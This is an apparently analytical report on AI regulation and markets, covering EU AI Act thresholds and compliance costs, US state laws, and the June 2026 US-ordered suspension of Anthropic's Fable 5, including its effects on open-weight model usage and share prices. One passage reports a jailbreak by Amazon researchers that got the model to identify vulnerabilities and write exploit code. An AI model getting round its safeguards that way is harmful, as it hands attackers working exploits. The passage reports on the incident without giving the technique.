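An open model with systemic risk gets no exemption. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter it uses per token, times the number of tokens it trains on. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so it took around 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Yet DeepSeek reported that V3 scored higher than Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks.

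Developers who train efficiently can therefore stay below the threshold even if their models are just as dangerous. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, makes this easier because the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the stronger model. It does count the compute used to generate the outputs, unless they are publicly available. The Commission can still decide that a model below the threshold poses a systemic risk.

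*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs around $100 million. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations would cost $10 million and 10²³ would cost $100,000. The 10²³ threshold therefore covers many companies that train their own models, and a well-funded start-up could reach the 10²⁵ threshold. If computing gets cheaper and the Commission doesn't change the thresholds, they will apply to smaller and smaller developers.

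Some of the extra duties also suit open-weight models badly. Guarding the weights against theft matters before release but is pointless afterwards. A developer often won't hear about a serious incident, and so can't report it, if the model runs on someone else's computers.

### Companies that modify a model

Most businesses that adapt an open-weight model do not take on the duties of a model developer. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, they have to document only the modification. China's filing rules are much stricter about fine-tuning.

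For DeepSeek-V3, a third would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or $1.1 million at the 2025 price. Few businesses spend that much on adapting a model. For a model that took 10²³ operations to train, the threshold is about $33,000, which a small company could easily exceed. The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models equally. But smaller models don't require less paperwork, so the paperwork is a greater burden on companies that modify them.

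If the original model has systemic risk, a company that exceeds the threshold must meet all the systemic-risk duties for its own version. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* argues that even a stricter threshold of 15% would affect only large organizations, because 15% of a $100 million training run is $15 million. That reasoning works for the largest models but not for small ones, which cost much less to train.

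The Commission also treats a customer as the model's provider if a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from its license and the customer builds the model into a product for Europeans anyway. A developer can therefore avoid the rules by excluding the EU, and its customers there either lose access or take on the duties. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) gives the example of Meta, which declined to release an advanced model in the EU and cited regulatory uncertainty.

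### Enforcement as of December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not impose penalties until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test models and order changes. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

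That maximum is much harsher for a small company. A laboratory with annual revenue of €10 billion risks a fine of €300 million, or 3% of its revenue, while an open-weight developer with annual revenue of €3 million risks €15 million, or five times its revenue. The Commission is unlikely to fine a small developer that much, because fines have to be proportionate, but the possibility may still worry investors and customers.

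The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, now start in December 2027 or in 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendments did not postpone the AI Office's new powers over models. The AI Office now also has sole responsibility for systems whose developer made the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, reports that the amendments include further simplifications for small companies. The original Act already provided for these companies to get priority access to supervised test programs, training and dedicated advice lines, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) describes.

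Enforcement has begun with requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Developers of models with systemic risk received additional requests. By late November, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

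Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began. Several civil society groups complained in an open letter, summarized by Uuk, that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, and to use its powers to fine developers and remove models from the market.

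### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties for models. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers can comply in other ways, but they may then get more requests from the Commission for information and for access to their models. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code, and it may reduce any fines they face. This puts pressure on developers to sign, but it falls well short of de facto licensing because they can still release models without signing.

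The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included about two dozen companies. Among them were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, the French open-weight developer Mistral, and much smaller companies such as Pleias. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called the copyright rules an overreach and other parts of the Code harmful to innovation. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

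PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Meta, argued in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that signatories would face a heavier burden than companies that did not sign.

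Meta was then the best-known American publisher of open weights, but neither its objection to the Code nor xAI's was mainly about openness. Mistral signed, which suggests that an open-weight developer can accept the Code. Signing may reassure business customers, as the Commission expects, but there is little public evidence that it has increased any signatory's sales.

### What compliance costs

The most widely quoted cost estimates are for high-risk systems, not models.

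| Estimate | What it covers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17% of a system's cost | High-risk system | The company meets none of the requirements already |
| Up to €400,000 | Some types of system | The company builds a quality management system from nothing |
| About $600,000, then $100,000 a year | High-risk system | German official estimate from 2024 |
| 5 staff for 3 months, plus outside evaluation | General-purpose model | An early draft of the Act and San Francisco salaries |

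*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites the first two figures from earlier research. The third comes from *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The last is an assumption in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo for policymakers.

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules, used the research behind the 17% figure to predict that the Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels institute that had helped produce the figure, replied that it applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be a small minority. They also pointed out that many companies already did some of the required work, such as keeping records and testing for errors. The CEPS researchers had the better argument about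 the total cost, but a small company is less likely to have done that work already, so its cost may be close to the maximum.

None of this measures the cost of the model rules, but a rough calculation can show how the exemption changes it. Suppose a developer has 20 employees and spends €5 million a year, and a month of an employee's time costs €10,000. It publishes one open-weight model, and the copyright policy and training summary take three months of one person's time and €20,000 in legal fees. If the developer loses the exemption because of its license, the additional documents double both the time and the legal fees.

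A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations would need the memo's 15 months of staff time and, say, €350,000 for outside testing and lawyers. It would also have to spend about €10 million more on training, raising its yearly spending to €15 million. For comparison, suppose a laboratory that spends €10 billion a year does ten times as much compliance work on its model.

| Developer | Compliance cost | Share of yearly spending |
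|---|---|---|
| 20 people, exempt open model | €50,000 | 1% |
| 20 people, exemption lost | €100,000 | 2% |
| 20 people, open model with systemic risk | €500,000 | 3.3% |
| Large laboratory, model with systemic risk | €5 million | 0.05% |

On these assumptions, the exemption saves a small developer €50,000. A developer that could earn more than that by charging companies for a license would do better to give up the exemption. For a small developer with a systemic-risk model, the cost is 67 times as large a share of spending as it is for the large laboratory. Even so, that €500,000 is only 5% of the cost of training the model, so training remains the bigger obstacle. The staff time may be a bigger burden than the money, since 15 person-months is 6% of a year's work for 20 people.

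Apart from the memo's staffing assumption, the inputs are guesses, and doubling the legal and testing costs would change the shares a good deal. The large laboratory would still have the lighter burden unless its costs grew almost in proportion to its size. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* also describes the burden as especially significant for small companies and individual developers, who often lack legal expertise, but doesn't measure it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws a similar lesson from European privacy law and recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies.

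### Whether the exemption makes developers more open

An exemption could also persuade a developer to publish a model that it would otherwise have kept closed. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) examine this with game theory in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. One company develops a general-purpose AI model and decides how open to make it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second company then adapts the model for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. A regulator sets the level of openness that counts as "open source", and a developer that falls short pays a penalty. This penalty can represent the cost of the duties that an exemption would have removed.

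Opening the model makes it cheaper for the second company to improve. The developer gains reputation and saves on hosting, but gives up some direct revenue and has to pay for documenting and releasing the model. It keeps the model closed if the penalty *p* is below

*p* = *θ*(*δα₁* + *α₀* − *εα₁* − *cα₁*)

where *θ* is the required openness, *α₀* is the model's original performance and *α₁* its performance after adaptation. The developer's share of revenue from a closed model is *δ*, its reputational gain from openness is *ε* and the cost of running the model is *c*.

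Suppose performance is 1 both before and after adaptation, *δ* is 0.5, *ε* is 0.15 and *c* is 0.01. If the regulator sets the required openness at 0.5, the penalty has to reach 0.67 to make the developer open its model, while the model's total revenue is 1. If performance is five times higher, the penalty has to reach 3.35. If the penalty is lower than that, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed.

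Qiu and colleagues find that when a model is weak, a well-chosen rule can benefit both its developer and the company that adapts it, because the adapting company improves the model enough to raise their joint revenue. When the model is strong, a rule can at best move money from the developer to the adapting company. If the penalty and the required openness are both too high, the developer doesn't release the model at all.

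This suggests that the AI Act's exemption has little influence on whether developers open their best models. Developers would lose the most revenue by opening those models, and the exemption does not apply above 10²⁵ operations. The exemption could matter more for a less capable model that earns its developer little. However, the analysis leaves out rival developers and safety risks, and price competition was a plausible reason why Chinese developers published strong models.

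### Whether disclosure helps competition

Forcing a developer to be more open may also lead it to raise its prices. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study an established developer, a business customer that adapts its AI model, and a competitor that arrives later. The established developer first chooses a high or low fee and how much to disclose. Disclosure makes it easier for the customer to adapt the developer's model, but also to switch to the competitor. Meanwhile, the customer gains experience that is useful only with the established developer's model.

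If experience matters little, the developer discloses everything, charges the high fee and lets the customer leave. If it matters more, the developer discloses less to keep the customer. If it matters a great deal, the developer charges the low fee so that the customer uses the model heavily and becomes reluctant to leave. The developer can then disclose more again.

A rule that requires full disclosure can make society worse off only in this last case. The developer can no longer keep the customer, so it has no reason to charge the low fee and raises it. In a numerical example from Xu and colleagues, the strength of this experience effect can range from 0 to 0.267, and by their formulas the rule does harm only above about 0.257. At 0.26, the quality of the customer's application falls from 5.4 to 3.1 in the first period and rises from 13.6 to 14.1 in the second. The total benefit to companies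 and users falls by about 3%.

The harm is possible, but in this example it is small and occurs only under fairly special conditions. It can disappear if customers can also apply their experience with one model to others. The AI Act also requires much less than full disclosure. Most of the documentation goes to regulators or to companies that build on the model, and a public summary of training data won't help a customer switch much. Xu and colleagues don't include the safety benefits of disclosure or the cost of complying.

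### Compliance that satisfies only the paperwork

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) addresses a different weakness. A developer can meet a documentation requirement without making its model much safer. In this analysis, a developer decides how easy its product is to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. Business customers then decide how closely to monitor the product. The regulator needs evidence to punish the developer, and the developer controls much of that evidence.

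The developer makes its product just auditable enough to satisfy customers' purchasing rules, because further openness would cost money and make punishment more likely. Customers who can't easily switch have little reason to look for problems, since they could do little about any they found. That further reduces the chance of punishment, so the developer spends less on safety.

In the paper's example, the chance of harm is 60% if the developer does nothing. It falls to 37% when switching is hard and nobody else audits the product, and to 27% when switching is easy. Adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. These numbers are illustrative rather than estimated, and the analysis includes only one developer.

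The result supports the complaint that the AI Act relies too much on developers' declarations. It can also be used to defend the exemption for open models, although the paper doesn't discuss it. Outside researchers can test a published model without the developer's permission, and a customer can often move it to another host. An open-weight developer may therefore face more scrutiny even though it has less paperwork to complete, at least if someone does the tests.

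### California's vetoed bill

California tried a stricter approach in 2024 with State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors every year, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as attacks causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

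Open-weight developers and their supporters, including Meta and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, objected that nobody can shut down copies on other people's computers. They also feared that a developer would be responsible for what others did with modified versions, which would discourage companies from publishing weights. That would hurt universities and start-ups that rely on those weights, even though the bill didn't cover them directly.

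Supporters replied that the threshold excluded nearly every start-up. Wiener also amended the bill so that the shutdown requirement applied only to copies under the developer's control. If another company spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model and used enough compute, it would become responsible for the new version.

These changes largely resolved the objection about shutdown, but not the one about modified versions. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less than $10 million, so the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care against the cheapest and most likely kind of misuse. Contrary to what some critics implied, the developer would not have been automatically liable for every misuse, but nobody knew what a court would consider reasonable care for a model that its developer could not monitor or recall.

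Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for a different reason. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A year later, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but reserves the main duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must publish basic information about each new model. Both groups must report critical safety incidents to the state.

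New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. An earlier version defined large developers by what they spent on computing, but the amended act uses the same revenue threshold as SB 53. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | EU AI Act (models) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
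|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for the strictest duties | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue threshold | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Exemption for open weights | Partial | None | None |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of revenue, if higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The state laws protect small developers more reliably than the AI Act does. The 20-person developer in the earlier example has no duties under them, even if its model is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A start-up that raised $100 million for a larger training run would still avoid the main duties until its revenue passed $500 million. Compliance work costing $5 million would then take about 1% of revenue, so the new duties shouldn't seriously strain the company.

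Neither state exempts open-weight models, unlike the federal review framework of August 2026. A company as large as Meta or Alibaba has the same duties whether or not it publishes its weights. A company that does publish them can still meet most of these duties, because SB 53 requires plans and reports rather than the shutdown capability and annual audits in SB 1047. Reporting incidents is still harder for open-weight developers.

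The states achieved this partly by requiring less. A revenue threshold also lets a developer with a dangerous model but low revenue avoid most of the rules. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so developers can't be sure either law will last.

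## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The laws in Europe, California and New York let a developer release a model without the government's approval. In June 2026, after Anthropic had released its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and Fable was unavailable for almost three weeks. According to the research firm Gartner, quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

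### The order and its reversal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 remained available.

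A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish the letter, so the public knows the reasons mainly from Anthropic, which had a stake in the dispute.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the suspension to a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, found by Amazon researchers. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. If Anthropic is right, anyone could still get this ability after the order by downloading an open-weight model.

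On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of tighter restrictions on coding and biology. A business that had tested Fable in June therefore had a reason to test it again.

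### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable was offline. On June 26 it gave the model to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* put the number at about 20, each approved by the government. CAISI tested the model further. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared the model for broad release, and OpenAI set the public launch for the next day.

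This looks like de facto licensing. An executive order of June 2 had called only for a voluntary review, so OpenAI could in principle have refused, but refusing would have been risky when the government had just forced a competitor to withdraw its best model. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default" but called the preview the strongest path to a broad release. Fear of a similar order can't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, though. According to a source in Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic cut off its models.

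The delay probably disrupted customers less than a withdrawal would have, because almost nobody had built anything on GPT-5.6 yet. But it gave the chosen partners a head start of nearly two weeks. The partial return of Mythos also favored selected American organizations. In both cases, the government influenced which businesses could use the most capable models first.

### From reassurance to withdrawal risk

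Before Fable's launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together with Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. The US government stopped Fable's use three days after the launch, although a customer could reasonably have taken the testing as a sign that the government was comfortable with the model.

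According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had ordered the suspension, so a good technical result evidently does not guarantee that a model will stay available.

A buyer now has to weigh two effects of government involvement. In the earlier example, passing a review lowered the chance of a serious flaw from 10% to 4.3%. If a flaw would cost the buyer $1 million, the pass is worth $57,000. But suppose government involvement also creates the withdrawal risk described earlier, with its expected loss of $100,000. The buyer would then prefer a model that the government had never examined and couldn't withdraw. If a tested fallback reduced the damage from $5 million to $500,000, the expected loss would fall to $10,000, and the buyer would prefer the reviewed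 model.

These numbers are invented, and they assume that a review makes a cut-off more likely. It might instead make one less likely, because officials who find a problem before release, as they tried to do with GPT-5.6, have less reason to withdraw the model later. Anthropic seems to have drawn this conclusion. It promised the government earlier access to its models, dedicated research teams and a significant amount of computing power. A small developer would struggle to match that offer.

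Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would at least make the risk of a suspension easier for customers to estimate.

### What buyers and advisers did

The immediate damage was probably small. *Total Recall*, an analysis by the research firm Forrester, pointed out that most companies had not had time to build Fable into their products. They could also fall back on Opus 4.8, from the same supplier. A suspension six months after release would have been much worse.

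Forrester advised companies to prepare for model suspensions by testing fallback models in advance, making it easy to redirect work to another supplier, and listing every process that depends on a particular model. It also advised them to ask their software vendors about the same preparations, because a company that never bought Fable could still lose a tool that runs on it. Gartner warned that unpredictable government intervention was now an operational risk.

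Forrester thought that simply switching to a European or Chinese supplier was the wrong response, since those suppliers are subject to their own governments and export controls. But it recommended exploring foreign models as backups and running models locally. That advice favors open-weight models as backups, though their developers might earn little if customers never need them.

Foreign customers had more reason to worry, because the order was directed at them. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, called the suspension an example of overreliance on certain models and said, "It is never a good idea to have one option." Earlier in June, before the order, the European Union had launched a plan to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models, especially open ones, would be an attractive backup for some uses.

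The Information reported that open models were benefiting from the government's actions. Developers and executives said they had been "burned" by building on closed models such as Fable. The company it named as an example, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, was experimenting with GLM 5.2 and Kimi, but its stated reason was to keep its AI spending flat, not fear of another suspension.

### Zhipu's shares

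Investors seemed to believe that Chinese developers would gain. Shares in Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, closed at HK$1,457 in Hong Kong on Monday, June 15, up 32.8% from Friday. The order had arrived early on Saturday morning, Hong Kong time, so Monday was the first trading day after it.

But Zhipu had other good news. It had just released GLM-5.2, its most powerful model, and planned to publish the weights that week, as Chang reported in the *South China Morning Post*. JPMorgan and Bank of America also raised their bets on the company, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu shares jump* (2026). By Friday, the shares had fallen 45% from their May 29 peak, according to Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026). The price had dropped because early investors would soon be free to sell, so some of Monday's rise may have been a rebound.

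An event study tries to isolate the effect of news on a share price. It first estimates how the share normally moves with the market, then calculates the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return)

Here *α* is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and *β* is how strongly the share follows the market. Suppose *α* is zero, *β* is 1.5 and the market rose by 2% on Monday. The expected return is then 3%, and the abnormal return is about 30%. This calculation removes the effect of the general market, but the 30% still includes the effects of the order, the new model and the banks' reports.

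Separating the order's effect on Zhipu's shares from the effect of Zhipu's own news requires a comparison with a company that the order would also have helped but that had no new model. MiniMax, another Chinese open-weight developer listed in Hong Kong, is a candidate. Its shares had fallen by about half over the same two weeks for the same reason. If its abnormal return on Monday was 18%, that would be a rough estimate of the order's effect on Zhipu too, and Zhipu's own news would account for the other 12 points.

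Even this comparison could mislead, since MiniMax's shares might have rebounded without the order, or fallen because GLM-5.2 was a strong competitor. The end of the suspension offers a second test, but it is also hard to interpret. If the order had raised Zhipu's value, the shares should have lost some of the gain as the US government relented in late June. However, investors could see the restoration coming, and the restriction on selling Zhipu's shares ended on July 8.

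Good news about a model can move Zhipu's shares this much. They rose by as much as 42% on a later Monday, and *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion* (Chang and Feng) linked that rise to GLM-5.2's second place in a ranking of coding models. The June 15 rise is therefore poor evidence of the order's effect. It also reflects what investors expected, which may differ from what customers did.

### Traffic to open-weight models

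Better evidence comes from companies that route requests to many AI models. One of them, Vercel, publishes monthly figures for its AI Gateway. The table combines Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) with two news reports of the company's data. The December figure is from Gillin's *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (2026), and the August figures are from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

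| Month | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% | Not reported |
| April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| August 2026 | 56% | 14% |

The share has since passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

The timing of these changes fits poorly with the claim that the suspension sent business to open models. DeepSeek's share rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May, the month before the order, after it introduced its V4 models. On June 24, twelve days into the suspension, open-weight models had 28.4% of the gateway's tokens, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Their average for all of June was about the same. The jump from 36% to 56% came in August, a month after Fable returned.

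Customers who urgently wanted to leave could have done so in June, because changing models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code. Companies in less of a hurry might have taken a few weeks to act on the lesson of the suspension.

The open-weight developers also took most of their share from Google, which the order didn't affect. Google's share of tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 24% in June and 10.7% in July, and most of what it lost in July went to DeepSeek. Anthropic's share fell only from 32% in June to 30% in July.

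Fable was too small to explain much of the change. In July it accounted for 13.2% of the gateway's spending, or about a fifth of the spending on Anthropic's models. Data from the payments company Ramp imply that a Fable token costs about 1.9 times Anthropic's average, so Fable would have had roughly 3% of all tokens on the gateway. Even if all of those tokens had moved to open-weight models, they would account for only a small part of the rise of 27 percentage points between June and August. The suspension could have had a larger effect only if it worried customers who had never used Fable.

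Vercel's most direct evidence about Fable's customers is ambiguous. When the model returned, its daily volume went back almost exactly to its level before the suspension, but nine in ten of the teams that used it in July were new. Some early customers may have left for good, but most of July's users would have been new anyway, because Fable had been on sale for only four days in June, compared with 31 in July. The figures also do not show where the early customers went, and they may have stayed with Opus 4.8 or tried GPT-5.6.

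A more convincing test would compare teams that used Fable before June 12 with similar teams that used only Opus 4.8. If the first group later moved more of its work to open-weight models, the suspension would be a likely cause.

OpenRouter, another routing company, has seen a similar rise. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the week of December 1, 2025, to 73% in the week of November 9, 2026. Much of this growth also came before the suspension. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz had put their share of OpenRouter's traffic at 69.1% by early June, though his figure leaves out unnamed models and so isn't strictly comparable with the others.

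### Price as an explanation

Open-weight models were much cheaper. In August they handled 56% of Vercel's tokens for 14% of the spending, so closed models cost about eight times as much per token on average. GLM 5.2 cost about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, the most used model on the gateway in July, cost a sixteenth of the average.

According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, businesses paid roughly $10 per million tokens for Fable, about twice what they paid for GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best model. Tunguz estimated in August that the most popular models on OpenRouter cost about $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Fable. The two figures for Fable probably differ because input and output tokens have different prices, so the average depends on the mix.

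New models also matter. Moonshot, which released Kimi K3 on July 16, and Z.ai together accounted for more than 90% of July's growth in the open-weight share of spending. Both companies charged at least eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek, so customers were no longer choosing open-weight models only for the simplest work. The effect of Z.ai's GLM 5.2 is especially hard to separate from that of the suspension, because Vercel's customers first got the model on June 16, while Fable was offline.

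A company that has already connected an open-weight model to save money also has a fallback, at little extra cost, if a closed model is withdrawn. The suspension may have given some companies another reason to adopt open-weight models, which they already wanted to do to save money.

### What US businesses paid for

In Ramp's data, by contrast, the share of US businesses paying Anthropic rose after the June suspension. The data cover payments by about 70,000 companies. The share was 43.5% in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports a share of 43.8% for August.

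Only 6.4% of businesses paying for AI in August used platforms that offer open-weight models, up from 6.1% in July. Many of those platforms also sell closed models. Ramp found that companies buying AI for the first time still chose the American developers, while some heavy users were adding open-weight models.

Many large companies seem to have been at the same early stage. About one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June. In November, Gillin reported that enterprises were matching models to tasks rather than abandoning the most advanced ones.

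The most widely quoted figure is that three suppliers hold about 88% of enterprise use of language models in the United States. It comes from a Menlo Ventures report (2025) that, according to Aigazine, gave Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those shares alone imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 2,770, well into the highly concentrated range. The report appeared in December 2025, before the suspension, so it can't be used to tell whether the suspension changed these shares.

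Each of these sources covers a different part of the market, and each publisher has something to gain from the results.

| Source | What it covers | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Applications that use its gateway, with spending estimated from list prices | Sells a service for switching between models |
| OpenRouter | Developers and companies that use its platform | Sells a similar service |
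| Ramp | Payments by US businesses that use Ramp | Sells tools for managing AI spending |
| Menlo Ventures | US enterprises, including a survey of about 500 executives | Invests in Anthropic |

Routing services attract customers who like to switch models, and they miss businesses that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Their data therefore probably overstates the share of open-weight models in the whole market. But none of the four sources would fully count the usage of a bank that downloads a free model and runs it on its own machines. Vercel's monthly shares also count only four open-weight developers that host their own models, which leaves out Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

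Even within one dataset, market concentration looks different when measured by tokens than by spending. In July the HHI on Vercel's gateway was between about 1,800 and 2,000 by tokens but more than 4,200 by spending, because Anthropic received 65% of the money. Anthropic's share of spending had dipped from 65% in May to 61% in June before recovering. Open-weight models were handling a larger share of tokens, but the suspension didn't leave spending any less concentrated.

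### Anthropic's revenue and stock market listing

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the suspension order, and then rebounded, according to the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026). The rebound suggests that the suspension did not drive many customers away. Annualized revenue rose 38%, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, though some investors had hoped for more than $80 billion.

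Fable sold less well than expected. Two months after its release, it accounted for about 11% of what businesses in Ramp's data spent on Anthropic's models. Analysts and investors told Hammond that political uncertainty had come to matter less than price and performance. Many of those investors own shares in Anthropic, so they have reason to play down the political risk, but the price gap makes their explanation plausible.

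Ramp's chief economist also blamed data retention rules, which Hammond's article attributes to the Trump administration. Anthropic's June 12 statement describes a 30-day retention requirement as its own policy, adopted to help detect jailbreaks. If that is the same requirement, it deterred some customers from using Fable independently of the order.

Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated in June that the order had reduced the chance of a listing before May 21, 2027, from about 88% to 78%. It expected the main obstacle to be disclosure, because the prospectus would have to explain that the government could switch off Anthropic's best product at short notice, and regulators might examine that closely. Investors would learn of the risk from such a warning, but not how many customers had left because of it.

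By August, investors expected the listing to value Anthropic at $2 trillion or more, according to Hammond, up from the $965 billion that Bove gives for its May funding round. They clearly didn't regard withdrawal risk as fatal. The risk may still have lowered their valuation, but the rise can't show by how much, because Anthropic's revenue was growing so quickly over the same months.

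## The August 2026 US review framework and its exemption for open models

The US government was still deciding how to review new models when it suspended Fable and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Officials finished a review framework by August 1, 2026, but have not published it. According to news reports, it covers the most capable closed models from American developers and exempts open-weight ones. Some developers therefore face a review that their competitors do not, and observers disagree about which group will benefit.

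### From testing agreements to an executive order

The Commerce Department set up CAISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The EA Crux Project's *US AISI* dates the institute's first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. These agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025 but kept the testing. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as AI Law Wiki (2026) reported.

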